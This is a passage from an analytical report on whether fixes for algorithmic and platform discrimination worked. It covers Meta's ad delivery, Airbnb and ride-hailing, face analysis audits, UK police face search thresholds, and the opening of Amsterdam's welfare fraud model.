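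The four-monthly schedule called for reports on five more complete periods before oversight ended. It is unclear whether Meta and Guidehouse produced them, or whether VRS is still running. The gap on the website may only mean that the site was not updated. But the settlement no longer requires Meta to meet the coverage targets or to report, since both duties ended with its term.

Outside auditors can still test the system. Imana and colleagues used only tools that any advertiser can use, and at $20 per ad, their 36 pairs with and without VRS cost at most $1,440. An auditor could repeat those pairs, with the published results as the baseline, to see whether a housing label still changes who sees an ad and how much it costs. This time the auditor should take the target from the matched audience, because the average of the labelled ads will no longer indicate the target if Meta has switched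 VRS off.

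## Airbnb and ride-hailing: changing what users see, 2016 to the present

Airbnb hosts decide whether to accept a guest, and ride-hailing drivers decide whether to collect a passenger. The platforms don't make these decisions, so they have no model to retrain, but they control what hosts and drivers see when deciding. Several platforms have tried to reduce discrimination by showing less information about the guest or passenger.

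### An experiment with 20 guest accounts

Edelman, Luca and Svirsky (2017), in *Racial Discrimination in the Sharing Economy*, tested how Airbnb hosts responded to guests with Black and white names. In July 2015 they created 20 guest accounts that had no photos and differed only in name, and sent about 6,400 messages to hosts in Baltimore, Dallas, Los Angeles, St. Louis and Washington, D.C. The names came from Bertrand and Mullainathan's hiring experiment. Each host received one message, from a randomly chosen account, asking about a weekend roughly eight weeks away.

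Hosts accepted about 50 percent of the guests with white names and 42 percent of those with Black names. The 8-point gap had a standard error of about 2 points. The next table gives the acceptance rate for each name.

| | White names | Black names |
|---|---|---|
| Women | Anne 56%, Laurie 50%, Allison 49%, Meredith 49%, Kristen 48% | Tamika 47%, Latoya 43%, Lakisha 42%, Tanisha 40%, Latonya 35% |
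| Men | Brent 48%, Greg 45%, Brett 44%, Todd 43%, Brad 41% | Darnell 38%, Rasheed 38%, Jermaine 36%, Tyrone 36%, Jamal 33% |

Each rate comes from only about 250 to 340 messages, so small differences between individual names mean little. But every white woman's name did better than every Black woman's name, and the same was true for men. If race had no effect, the chance of this happening for both sexes would be about 1 in 63,500.

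The gap came from outright refusals. Hosts gave a plain "no" to 28 percent of guests with Black names and 21 percent of guests with white names, but ignored about 14 percent of each group. The gap was similar for hosts who shared their home and hosts who let several properties, and for cheap and expensive listings. It was smaller among the 29 percent of hosts with a recent review from a Black guest, at an estimated 4 points with a standard error of 3, though Edelman and colleagues describe discrimination as disappearing in that group.

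The researchers had planned to cover 20 metropolitan areas and collect about 10,000 responses. Airbnb blocked their automated tools more and more quickly, then shut down the accounts. They considered concealing their methods but decided against it. An outside auditor repeating the experiment would face the same obstacle, so Airbnb has considerable power over whether a comparable re-audit can happen.

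### What Airbnb changed

Airbnb's corrections began with a review by Laura Murphy, a civil rights specialist the company had hired. Murphy (2016) submitted *Airbnb's Work to Fight Discrimination and Build Inclusion* to Airbnb that September. The table lists the main changes to the booking process since then.

| Date | Change | Airbnb's estimate of the effect on the gap between Black and white guests |
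|---|---|---|
| From 2016 | More homes on Instant Book, which confirms a booking without the host's approval | No separate figure |
| October 2018 | Hosts see a guest's photo only after accepting | Less than 0.5 points, about a fifth of the gap |
| January 2022 | Hosts see only the initials of guests from Oregon until the booking is confirmed | No figure |
| November 2022 | More guests qualify for Instant Book | No separate figure |
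| By 2024 | Hosts see pending requests more prominently | No separate figure |

In 2015, few of the hosts in the experiment offered Instant Book. By July 2019, guests could use it for nearly 70 percent of Airbnb's accommodation, according to Airbnb (2020). However, hosts can restrict it to guests with a good record on the site, so newcomers may not be able to use it for some of these homes.

The small effect of hiding photos is unsurprising. The 2015 accounts had no photos, and hosts discriminated anyway, presumably because of the names. Edelman had objected that Airbnb's plan left both names and photos visible before booking (Fortune, 2016), but Airbnb's correction two years later hid only the photos.

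If the reduction of less than half a point was about a fifth of the gap, the gap was under roughly 2.5 points before the change and about 2 points or less afterwards. But Airbnb measured a gap of 2.7 points in 2021. The gap may have grown again, or the estimates may come from different samples or methods.

Airbnb's Oregon test hid Oregon guests' first names from hosts. It followed a 2019 settlement with three Black women who alleged that showing guests' names and photos let hosts discriminate, in violation of state law. Michigan Public (2022) reported that the test would run for two years. Guests from other states, whose first names hosts could still see, would make a natural comparison group for a difference-in-differences analysis. But Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024), published eleven months after the two years ended, does not mention the test.

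One possible reason is a lack of data, since Oregon has few Black residents. With success rates like those of 2021, Airbnb would have needed about 2,600 requests per group in each round to reliably detect that a 2.7-point gap had closed completely, and about 20,000 to detect that it had narrowed by 1 point. Even an inconclusive result, with its margin of error, would be useful to other platforms considering the same change.

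### How Project Lighthouse measures race

Airbnb launched Project Lighthouse in 2020 to measure disparities among its US users. It developed the project with Color Of Change, a racial justice organisation, and took advice from other civil rights and privacy groups.

The project uses perceived race, which Entrepreneur describes as a judgement from a guest's first name and profile photo. This is reasonable for studying discrimination, because hosts react to the race they perceive, which may differ from how guests describe themselves. To protect privacy, Airbnb analyses the data in aggregate and does not link perceived race to individual people or accounts, so it presumably cannot follow the same Black guests from one round to the next and has to compare separate samples.

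Hiding photos has made this measure less precise. Project Lighthouse may count a guest called Chris as Black because of his photo, but since 2018 a host deciding on his request has seen only the name "Chris". Including such guests will tend to shrink the measured effect of discrimination by name.

The main measure is the booking success rate, the share of reservation attempts that end in a confirmed booking after the guest clicks "Reserve". Airbnb has published two rounds of results.

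| Perceived race | 2021 | 2023 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 91.4% | 94.8% | +3.4 |
| White | 94.1% | 96.2% | +2.1 |
| Asian | 93.4% | 95.7–95.8% | +2.3 to +2.4 |
| Latino/Hispanic | 93.4% | 95.7–95.8% | +2.3 to +2.4 |
| Other or unknown | 93.2% | 95.8% | +2.6 |
| Gap between white and Black guests | 2.7 points | 1.4 points | −1.3 |

Airbnb first reported the 2021 rate for Latino and Hispanic guests as 94.4 percent, but its 2024 update gives 93.4 percent. The higher figure is probably a mistake, because it would put Latino guests above white guests, and Airbnb said in the original announcement that the widest gap was between Black and white guests.

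In September 2026, the web page *Fighting discrimination and making travel more open to all* still presented the 2024 report as Airbnb's latest, so the newest published figures describe bookings made in 2023.

### Why the gap narrowed

Chance is unlikely to explain the fall. The 2021 figures come from a random sample of 750,000 reservation requests. If Black guests made 5 percent of those requests, and the 2023 sample was as large, the standard error of the 1.3-point fall would be about 0.2 points.

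Much of the fall in the gap seems to reflect a general improvement in bookings. The share of white guests' attempts that failed dropped by 36 percent, from 5.9 to 3.8 percent. If Black guests' failure rate had dropped in the same proportion, the gap would have narrowed to about 1.7 points, which accounts for roughly three quarters of the fall. Black guests' attempts were 1.46 times as likely to fail as white guests' in 2021, and still 1.37 times as likely in 2023.

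This fits Airbnb's account. Making pending requests more prominent reduced the number that hosts never answered, which would help guests of every race. Black guests still benefited, with 3.4 more successful bookings per 100 attempts. Every group did better, which is the opposite of levelling down.

The shift to Instant Book could shrink the gap even if hosts treated the requests they review the same way as before. Suppose 60 percent of booking attempts use Instant Book and always succeed. An overall gap of 2.7 points then implies a gap of 6.75 points among the other 40 percent. If Instant Book's share rises to 80 percent and hosts' behavior doesn't change, the overall gap falls to 1.35 points. These shares are invented, but they show that a change in the mix alone could produce a fall as large as the one Airbnb reported.

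Guests face fewer decisions that a host could base on race, which was the purpose of the correction. Measuring whether hosts have become fairer would require the success rate for reviewed requests alone, but the published rates combine these with bookings that hosts don't review.

Hiding photos is therefore the only change that Airbnb credits with a specific reduction in the gap. Airbnb attributes the later improvement to "a number of factors", and two annual figures are not enough to work out how much each factor contributed. Randomised trials of the individual changes could have measured their separate effects.

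### When the operator is also the auditor

Airbnb can measure things that outsiders cannot. It has records of real guests with real reviews, while Edelman and colleagues had to use invented guests with empty profiles. Its 2021 sample was more than 100 times as large as theirs. It also knows which bookings went through Instant Book and which requests hosts ignored, which helps it diagnose discrimination as well as measure it.

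But Airbnb also chose the measure, the years and what to publish. Its update lists civil rights groups that gave guidance, but it doesn't name an outside auditor who recalculated the rates. The paid reviewer in the Facebook settlement could do that kind of recalculation, even with limited access. Murphy, who praises the results in the update's opening message, has advised Airbnb on discrimination since 2016.

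The choice of measure also means that the 2015 experiment cannot serve as a baseline for Project Lighthouse. The 8-point gap in 2015 is for enquiries sent to hosts in five cities through the site's "Contact" button, while the later gaps of 2.7 and 1.4 points are for reservation attempts across the country, most of them through Instant Book. The two measures could differ this much even if nothing had changed between 2015 and 2021. No comparable figure shows how large the gap was before Airbnb's first corrections.

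Individual complaints continue. WSB-TV's *Woman sues Airbnb, alleging she was denied Dunwoody rental* (2026) reports that a woman who believes she lost a booking because she is Black has sued Airbnb, two hosts and a property owner. One disputed case cannot show how common refusals are, and Airbnb has published no rates for the years since 2023.

### Ride-hailing: the same driver, a later decision

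Researchers from Stanford, MIT and the University of Washington tested ride-hailing services for discrimination in Boston and Seattle before platforms began to hide riders' details. Kubota (2016) reports in *Researchers find ride-share drivers discriminate based on race and gender* that Black riders waited longer and had more trips cancelled by drivers. Entrepreneur reports that, over nearly 1,500 trips, drivers cancelled more than twice as often on riders with Black-sounding names.

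Several platforms responded by removing information about a rider's race and gender from the request that drivers see. Drivers now see only the rider's general location before accepting. The rider's name, photo and exact pickup point appear afterwards, and drivers can still cancel.

In *When transparency fails*, Mejia and Parker (2021) tested whether this removed discrimination on a major platform they did not name. In autumn 2018, they requested 3,200 rides from one Washington, D.C. Metro station to Reagan National Airport. The accounts all had a 4.8 rating but different photos and names, such as Keisha, Jamal, Emily and Greg. Some photos had a rainbow overlay to signal support for LGBT rights. They counted how often a driver accepted a ride and then cancelled within three minutes.

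The study found no racial bias at the request stage. However, American University's *Ride Fair?* reports that after accepting a request, drivers were 2.5 to 3 times as likely to cancel on Black riders as on white riders. A rainbow overlay made cancellation about 1.5 times as likely. The study found no bias against women.

Mejia and Parker had run a smaller version of the experiment a year earlier, with 1,600 requests and one name for each combination of race and gender. Their *Online Appendix for "When Transparency Fails"* gives the counts, which the table combines across gender and the rainbow overlay.

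| 2017 version | Rides | Cancelled by driver | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White riders, off-peak | 395 | 13 | 3.3% |
| Black riders, off-peak | 388 | 32 | 8.2% |
| White riders, peak hours | 393 | 12 | 3.1% |
| Black riders, peak hours | 391 | 18 | 4.6% |

Across all hours, drivers cancelled on 6.4 percent of Black riders and 3.2 percent of white riders, a difference that chance would rarely produce. Riders of both races waited about 25 seconds for a driver to accept and got an estimated pickup time of about six minutes.

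The gap looks smaller at peak hours, when fares are higher, and Mejia and Parker suggest that the extra pay outweighs some drivers' prejudice. In the 2017 counts, the gap is 3.4 points smaller at peak hours, with a standard error of 2.2, which is only weak evidence. In the larger 2018 experiment, minority riders also had lower cancellation rates at peak times, which makes the pattern more credible. The 2017 evidence on the rainbow overlay is even weaker, with 39 cancellations among 781 rides with the overlay and 36 among 786 without it. All the rides with the overlay also came after those without it, a flaw the researchers fixed in 2018 by mixing the two.

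### Did the discrimination move?

Displacement can move discrimination to another group, as with Amsterdam's welfare fraud model. The concern in ride-hailing is a move to another step, as may have happened to Black renters between 1977 and 1989. If d is the chance that the first driver declines a request, and c is the chance that a driver who accepts then cancels, the chance that the first driver actually comes is

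P(first driver comes) = (1 − d) × (1 − c).

The next table uses invented figures to show what full displacement would look like.

| | Black riders, before | White riders, before | Black riders, after | White riders, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver declines the request | 10% | 4% | 5% | 5% |
| Driver accepts, then cancels | 3% | 3% | 9% | 3% |
| First driver comes | 87.3% | 93.1% | 86.5% | 92.2% |

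An auditor who measured only the request stage would report that the gap had fallen from 6 points to zero. But Black riders' overall disadvantage would have fallen only from 5.8 points to 5.7.

They might even be worse off. When a driver declines a request, the platform offers it to another driver within seconds, but a rider whose driver cancels has already waited and has to start again. In an article for LSE Business Review, Mejia and Parker argue that riders may therefore be better off if biased drivers turn them down early. They recommend that platforms either show riders' details from the start or hide them until the last possible moment.

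The evidence for displacement is less clear than the table suggests. Drivers in Boston and Seattle were already cancelling more than twice as often on riders with Black-sounding names before the change. The ratio in Washington was about 2 in 2017 and 2.5 to 3 in 2018, so service was still unequal even though drivers treated requests equally. Drivers who used to decline Black riders may have started cancelling on them instead, or the correction may have removed discrimination in requests and left an existing problem in cancellations. Distinguishing these explanations would require cancellation rates from the same city before and after the change, and Mejia and Parker had no baseline for Washington.

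The equal waiting times are also limited evidence of fairness at the request stage. Drivers could not see names or photos, so the result mainly confirms that the platform had hidden them. Drivers could see the general location, but it was always the same Metro station, so the experiment could not detect whether they avoided requests from mostly Black neighbourhoods. An auditor could test for this by requesting rides from different neighbourhoods with similar traffic and demand.

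Airbnb found that Black and Latino guests have fewer reviews than white and Asian guests, so they are less likely to qualify for Instant Book with hosts who require a record of good stays. Past refusals may be part of the reason, since guests whom hosts turn down get no review. Moving more homes to Instant Book could then help established guests while newcomers still depend on hosts' approval. The booking success rate also leaves out guests who enquire, are refused and never click "Reserve".

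After the reservation, the host sees the guest's photo and can still cancel, much as a ride-hailing driver can. Airbnb has introduced stricter penalties for some cancellations, but the booking success rate covers only the steps up to confirmation, so it cannot show whether hosts cancel more often on Black guests. A re-audit should report the gap between groups at each step, from the first enquiry to the completed stay, and the share of each group who get what they originally asked for.

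Hiding a rider's identity until just before pickup would delay the driver's decision even further. Parker expects that some drivers would then drive past Black passengers, as taxi drivers have done. The researchers could not have observed this because they ended each test after three minutes. An auditor checking that correction would need real passengers waiting at the kerb.

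## Face analysis software, 2017 to 2026

In face analysis, the software itself makes the errors, whereas Airbnb and the ride-hailing platforms left decisions to people and changed what those people could see. The developer can retrain the software, and an auditor can test the old and new versions on the same photographs.

### Gender Shades and its re-audit

In May 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru carried out a baseline audit of face analysis software for a study called Gender Shades. They tested products that classify the person in a photograph as male or female. IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii (whose product is called Face++) sold these products to developers to use in their applications. The auditors posed as an ordinary developer, so they needed no inside access.

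Buolamwini and Gebru also needed a better benchmark (a fixed set of test items). In some existing collections of faces, only 5.4 percent of the people had darker skin, so a product could fail badly on darker-skinned women and still get an excellent overall score. They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. In this Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, 44.6 percent of the people were women and 46.4 percent had darker skin.

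In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 with the same photographs and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The table gives the error rate for all faces and the gap between the highest and lowest error rates among four groups (darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men).

| | Gap, May 2017 (points) | Gap, August 2018 (points) | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 |
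|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.71 | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.52 | 6.2% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 33.7 | 3.6 | 9.9% | 1.6% |
| Amazon | – | 31.37 | – | 8.66% |
| Kairos | – | 22.5 | – | 6.60% |

All three companies narrowed the gap by improving accuracy for darker-skinned women, not by reducing it for lighter-skinned men. Error rates for darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points, while those for lighter-skinned men, already close to zero, fell by at most 0.3 points. Darker-skinned women still had the highest error rate in every product.

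Chance cannot explain drops this large. The benchmark contains roughly 270 darker-skinned women, so the standard error of IBM's drop, the smallest of the three, is under 4 points. Regression to the mean is also an unlikely explanation, because the auditors chose the companies for their market position rather than for bad results.

### Did public naming cause the improvement?

Raji and Buolamwini credit the way the auditors released their results, which followed a computer security practice called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. In this practice, a researcher reports a flaw privately, gives the company a fixed time to respond and then publishes. Raji and Buolamwini propose "coordinated bias disclosure" as the equivalent for fairness audits. On 19 December 2017, the auditors sent the three companies their paper, which named none of them. The New York Times published the results with the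 companies' names 52 days later. Buolamwini presented the study, along with IBM's updated results, at a conference on 24 February 2018.

IBM released a new version after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Face++ after 190. Raji and Buolamwini argue that naming several competitors at once put pressure on each, since none wanted to be the last to improve. IBM and Microsoft referred to Gender Shades when they announced their updates, which is good evidence that the audit influenced them.

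It is harder to say how much of that influence came from publicity. IBM released its update on 23 February, only two weeks after the newspaper article. Retraining and releasing a commercial product usually takes longer than that, so IBM had probably started work before the article appeared. The private notice carried an implicit threat of publication, so the effects of the warning and the headlines can't be separated by dates alone. Face++ seemed the least responsive in public, yet its gap fell the most. However, the researchers looked only at English-language statements and may have missed what its maker, Megvii, said in Chinese.

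The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is limited because neither company had a 2017 baseline. Their gaps in 2018 were larger than those of the three named companies, but might have been even larger in 2017. Raji and Buolamwini acknowledge that they cannot tell how fast these two companies improved.

The three named companies reduced their gaps by 22.4 points on average, and Amazon almost certainly improved by less. To match them, Amazon would have needed a gap of about 54 points in May 2017, which means misclassifying more than half of darker-skinned women, a worse result than random guessing. For Kairos, the same calculation gives a 2017 gap of about 45 points, which is possible but would have been larger than any gap the auditors found that year.

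Even so, Amazon may have improved less for reasons unrelated to whether the audit named it, such as different priorities or training data. Kairos is a poor comparison because its chief executive had responded publicly to Gender Shades, and the researchers included the company partly for that reason. Kairos was therefore under some of the same pressure as the named companies, so comparing them with it would understate the audit's effect.

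A stronger design would have been to test a dozen companies in 2017 and name a random half of them. But keeping the other companies' results secret for a year would have done some harm to the people their products misclassified.

### A benchmark that companies could copy

A product overfits a benchmark when it improves more on the test items than on the task itself. The auditors had not given the photographs to any company by the time of the re-audit, but their paper contained enough information for others to rebuild the benchmark, and IBM reported results on its own version. The photographs are official portraits of members of parliament, who are mostly middle-aged, so software tuned to them might still do badly on teenagers or on faces in poor light. Raji and Buolamwini raise the possibility of overfitting and suggest testing the products on a separate set of faces with a similar balance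 of groups.

The way the auditors counted errors also matters. For each group S, they calculated

error(S) = wrong answers in S / faces in S for which the software gave an answer.

The auditors left out photographs in which the software could not find a face. Suppose a product misclassifies 20 of 100 darker-skinned women. If its developer makes face detection stricter and the product no longer detects 15 of those 20 women's faces, its error rate falls to 5 out of 85, or 5.9 percent, even though it still serves the same 20 women badly. There is no sign that any company did this, but a re-audit should report the share of undetected faces in each group as well as the error rate.

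Leaving faces out can have a large effect on the measured error rate. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46 percent for darker-skinned women, counting only answers in which the software had at least 99 percent confidence. The auditors counted whichever answer the software rated more likely and found an error rate of 16.97 percent.

Both figures could be accurate for the same product. Suppose it classifies 1,000 darker-skinned women and gets 170 wrong, an error rate of 17 percent. If it is highly confident about 780 of them and gets 27 of those wrong, the error rate among confident answers is 3.5 percent. That rate excludes the other 220 women, 143 of whom it misclassified. IBM's figure is useful to a developer who discards uncertain answers, but only if the developer also knows how often each group gets no answer. The auditors' figure is more relevant to a developer who uses every answer.

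As part of its correction, IBM built a more diverse set of training photographs, called Diversity in Faces, from images on the photo-sharing site Flickr, without the consent of the people in them. In 2020 IBM left the face recognition market and shut down the product, so nobody can now audit it a third time.

### US government tests of a different task

Police forces and border agencies use face software mainly to establish who someone is, and correcting gender classification does not necessarily improve that. In verification, the software compares two photographs to determine whether they show the same person. A false positive is a match between photographs of two different people.

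The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published tests of 189 algorithms in 2019. In verification, false positive rates for Asian and African American faces were 10 to 100 times as high as for white faces, depending on the algorithm. African American women often had the highest rates. The results show that large disparities remained common in the industry on a task with more serious consequences than gender classification. They do not show that the earlier corrections had failed, because most of the algorithms tested were not the products in Gender Shades.

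A more recent figure appears worse. In March 2025, the best-performing algorithm's false positive rate among West African women older than 65 was 358 times its rate among Eastern European men between 35 and 50. CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, reports this figure in its article *Facial recognition technology* (2026), citing the Federation of American Scientists.

The earlier comparison used broad racial groups, while the later one used two extremes of region, age and sex, which naturally produces a larger ratio. The increase therefore does not mean that disparities have grown since 2019. A ratio can also be very large when both rates are tiny. If the men's rate were one in a million, the women's would be about one in 2,800. An agency deciding whether to use the algorithm needs both rates and the number of comparisons it expects to make.

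### The British police database

British police can search a photograph of an unknown person against about 19 million pictures taken of people in custody. The photograph, called the probe, may come from a security camera, a phone or a doorbell. The software lists the most similar custody pictures, which trained staff and an investigating officer are supposed to check before anyone acts on a match. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), police make around 25,000 of these searches a month on the Police National Database, using an algorithm from the German company Cognitec.

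The Home Office, the government department responsible for policing, upgraded the algorithm in 2021. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that in Home Office tests the following year, the new version found seven times as many correct matches as the old one. But the upgrade did not remove the disparity, as the tests also found more false positives for women than for men, and differences between racial groups.

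The department then commissioned an independent test from the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes how it worked. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly from acting agencies, and a database of about 180,000 custody pictures with equal numbers from six groups by ethnicity and sex. It made two kinds of search:

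- In 3,513 searches, the volunteer's picture was in the database. The true positive rate is the share of these searches that returned it.
- In 3,914 searches, the volunteer's picture was not in the database. The false positive rate is the share of these that returned somebody else.

Both rates depend on the match threshold, the similarity score a picture needs before the software lists it.

| Threshold | True positives, all | False positives, all | Black | Asian | White | Black women |
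|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 5.5% | 4.0% | 0.04% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 23.7% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 51.0% | 43.7% | 11.6% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate for Black volunteers was nearly 140 times the rate for white volunteers. That ratio is very imprecise because the white volunteers' rate, 0.04 percent, amounts to about one false match, and one more would have halved the ratio. The gap of about 5.5 percentage points is more reliable, though its standard error is about 1.5 points, more than double what it would be if every search had used a different person. At a threshold of 0.70, the ratio falls to 4.4 but the gap grows to 39 points.

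The highest threshold removed false positives but left a disparity in true positives. Among volunteers who were in the database, the software found 97.9 percent of Asian volunteers, 91.3 percent of white volunteers and 86.9 percent of Black volunteers. The laboratory thinks a missed match has little effect on the person in the photograph. That seems right for an innocent person, although a missed match may also leave a crime unsolved.

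False positives harm people whose pictures are in the database, who may become suspects in crimes they had nothing to do with. The laboratory estimated who these people would be if the probes had the same mix of ethnicity and sex as the people police arrest. At a threshold of 0.70, white men would make up about 69 percent of the probes but 29 percent of the top-ranked false matches. Asian men would make up 7 percent of the probes and 27 percent of those matches. The real database does not contain equal numbers from each group, so the actual shares will differ.

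### The dispute over the threshold

The police could have corrected much of the disparity in false positives by raising the threshold, and they briefly did. Wilding and Boffey report that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, then reversed the decision a month later because forces complained of fewer leads. The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56 to 14 percent. The council's own documents acknowledged that the higher threshold had significantly reduced the impact of bias.

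The police forces' complaint is hard to assess without knowing how many of the lost leads were correct. If the higher threshold kept 92 percent of correct matches and produced no false ones, as the 0.90 setting did in the laboratory, then most of the lost leads were false. Only about 15 percent of searches would have been for someone in the database, and nearly three quarters of the searches that returned a match at the old threshold would have returned only the wrong people.

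But police photographs are often much worse than the laboratory's, and a blurred picture of the right person may get a low score. The higher threshold might therefore have discarded many correct matches too. The police could have checked this by following up a random sample of the leads that the new threshold removed and measuring what share were correct in each ethnic group.

The Home Office and the council would not tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police were using in December 2025. The Home Office does state that at the operational setting, the software returned the right person in over 99 percent of the laboratory's searches for people who were in the database. Compared with the laboratory's figures, that rate suggests a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the disparity in false positives was substantial.

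Updating the software was another possible correction. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the police were running version 5.5 when version 5.9 was current. Cognitec says that later versions have significantly less bias. The laboratory tested only the version in use, so its results don't show whether this is true.

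### Twenty-one months from draft to publication

The Home Office received the draft findings in March 2024, according to *Police*, a written answer to Parliament by the minister Sarah Jones (Jones, 2026). Ministers learned of the bias in October 2024. The laboratory delivered its final report in April 2025 and updated it in October 2025, and the Home Office published it on 4 December 2025.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, had found out only the week before. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy commissioner called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the ICO earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

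The Gender Shades auditors published 52 days after giving private notice, on a date they chose. The laboratory was working for the Home Office, which decided when to publish. A confidential period can be useful if the operator spends it fixing the problem. During those 21 months, the police made a correction and then reversed it, and neither the public nor the regulator could object because they did not know about the bias. A fixed publication date in the laboratory's contract would have prevented most of the delay.

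### A replacement with no measured disparity

The Home Office chose an algorithm from the French company Idemia to replace Cognitec's. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) tested it on the same volunteers' photographs, with almost the same database. At any threshold between 3,052 and 3,981 on Idemia's scale, which differs from Cognitec's, the software found every volunteer who was in the database and returned no false matches, so there was no disparity between groups.

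Comparing the algorithms at settings where both make mistakes is more informative. The next table uses the settings where their overall false positive rates are most similar.

| False positive rate | Cognitec, threshold 0.80 | Idemia, threshold 2,212 |
|---|---|---|
| All volunteers | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| Black | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| White | 0.04% | 1.5% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 3.8% |
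| Black men | 0.4% | 0.8% |

The gap between Black and white volunteers fell from about 5.5 points with Cognitec's algorithm to 0.9 with Idemia's. At this setting, Idemia's algorithm showed no statistically significant differences between groups. With only 111 Black volunteers, the test could have missed a modest disparity, but it would probably have detected one as large as Cognitec's. Because both algorithms processed the same faces, differences between volunteers are unlikely to explain the improvement.

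Idemia's software also has disparities at some other settings. When the laboratory raised the threshold until the software found only 95 percent of all volunteers in the database, the software found 90.2 percent of Black women and 95.3 percent of Black men, a statistically significant difference. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of this test therefore says only that some settings have no significant demographic variation, and the Home Office promises to monitor the software in use.

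### Why this is not yet a re-audit of police use

The laboratory compared two products under the same conditions, which is a good way to choose between them. A re-audit of police use would have to measure what happens to people when officers search real photographs against the real database. Those conditions differ from the laboratory's in several ways.

The volunteers' faces were in focus, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. Security camera footage can be far worse, and the laboratory warns that the threshold may need adjusting for image quality. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* reports that inspectors also found a "sizeable portion" of recent custody pictures in Scotland unusable for facial recognition. The 2 percent match rate is not directly comparable with the laboratory's rates of over 99 percent, since many of the people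 the police were looking for may never have been in custody. If the new software produces fewer leads because of poor photographs, forces may again press for a lower threshold, at which the disparities could return.

The real database is also about 105 times as large as the laboratory's, and each extra picture is another chance of a false match. If every comparison carried the same small, independent risk, the false positive rate would grow according to

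FPR_large = 1 − (1 − FPR_small)^(N_large / N_small),

where N is the number of pictures. For Cognitec's software at a threshold of 0.85, a rate of 0.2 percent in the laboratory would become about 19 percent. Idemia's software made no false matches in 3,914 searches, but even if all of those searches were independent, that result would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.08 percent. In the full database, this could mean a false match in as many as 8 percent of searches. Comparisons are not really independent, and some algorithms adjust their scores for the size of the database, so these figures are a reason to test on the full database and not a forecast.

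The laboratory also used the same photographs to find Idemia's error-free range and to report the perfect result. With new photographs, some correct matches would probably score below 3,981 and some false ones above 3,051, which would narrow or eliminate the range. A fairer test would set the threshold in advance and then use new volunteers.

The laboratory did not test the officers who check the results. They may catch most false matches, or they may accept them more often for some groups than for others. The police had reported no wrongful arrests from database searches by November 2025, according to the documents that Wilding and Boffey saw. But POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, links this type of search to the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in January 2026. Wrongful arrests are only part of the harm, since officers may also question a person and let them go without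 recording a mistake.

The Home Office planned an operational test of Idemia's software for early 2026, followed by an evaluation. It also asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to find out whether the existing bias had affected anyone.

CaraComp summarises the inspectorate's findings, published in November 2026. Police made 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74 percent returned at least one possible match. The inspectors confirmed that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. In some cases, officers had relied on a possible match without enough further checks. Forces had also kept custody pictures that they should have deleted, which exposes more people to false matches.

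The 74 percent figure is higher than the 56 percent that the police considered normal before they briefly raised the threshold in 2024. If the two figures count the same thing, either the search had become more permissive since then or the photographs and the database had changed. In either case, the 74 percent figure shows no sign of a lasting correction to the threshold.

The inspectors also found that the police did not always record their searches. In a re-audit, an auditor can't calculate how often officers wrongly pursued people from each group without a record of whom they pursued and why. The police would have to improve their records before switching to the new software, or there will be no baseline to compare it with.

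The ICO audited five police forces and made 107 recommendations, and the forces accepted all of them at least in part, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. In the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the government announced an independent watchdog for police use of such technologies.

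The police could measure the effect of the new software by running both algorithms on the same real probes for a few months. Staff would check the results without knowing which algorithm had produced them, and record the ethnicity, sex and age of everyone they decided to investigate. The true identity is often unknown in real cases, so the auditor could add searches using ordinary security camera footage of volunteers who have never been in custody, for whom any match would be false. If the false positive rate were around 2 percent, reliably detecting a 1-percentage-point gap between two groups would take about 3,100 volunteers from each group. The laboratory's test had 111 Black and 168 white volunteers.

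## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model, 2021 to 2023

The laboratory tests of British police software could not show what happens in real searches. Amsterdam tested its corrected welfare fraud model on stored cases and then on live ones, and the results differed.

Smart Check screened applications for welfare benefits. Normally a caseworker reads each application and sends doubtful ones to investigators, who can request bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an MIT Technology Review feature republished by the Pulitzer Center. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of those it did investigate,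 and avoid bias against vulnerable groups.

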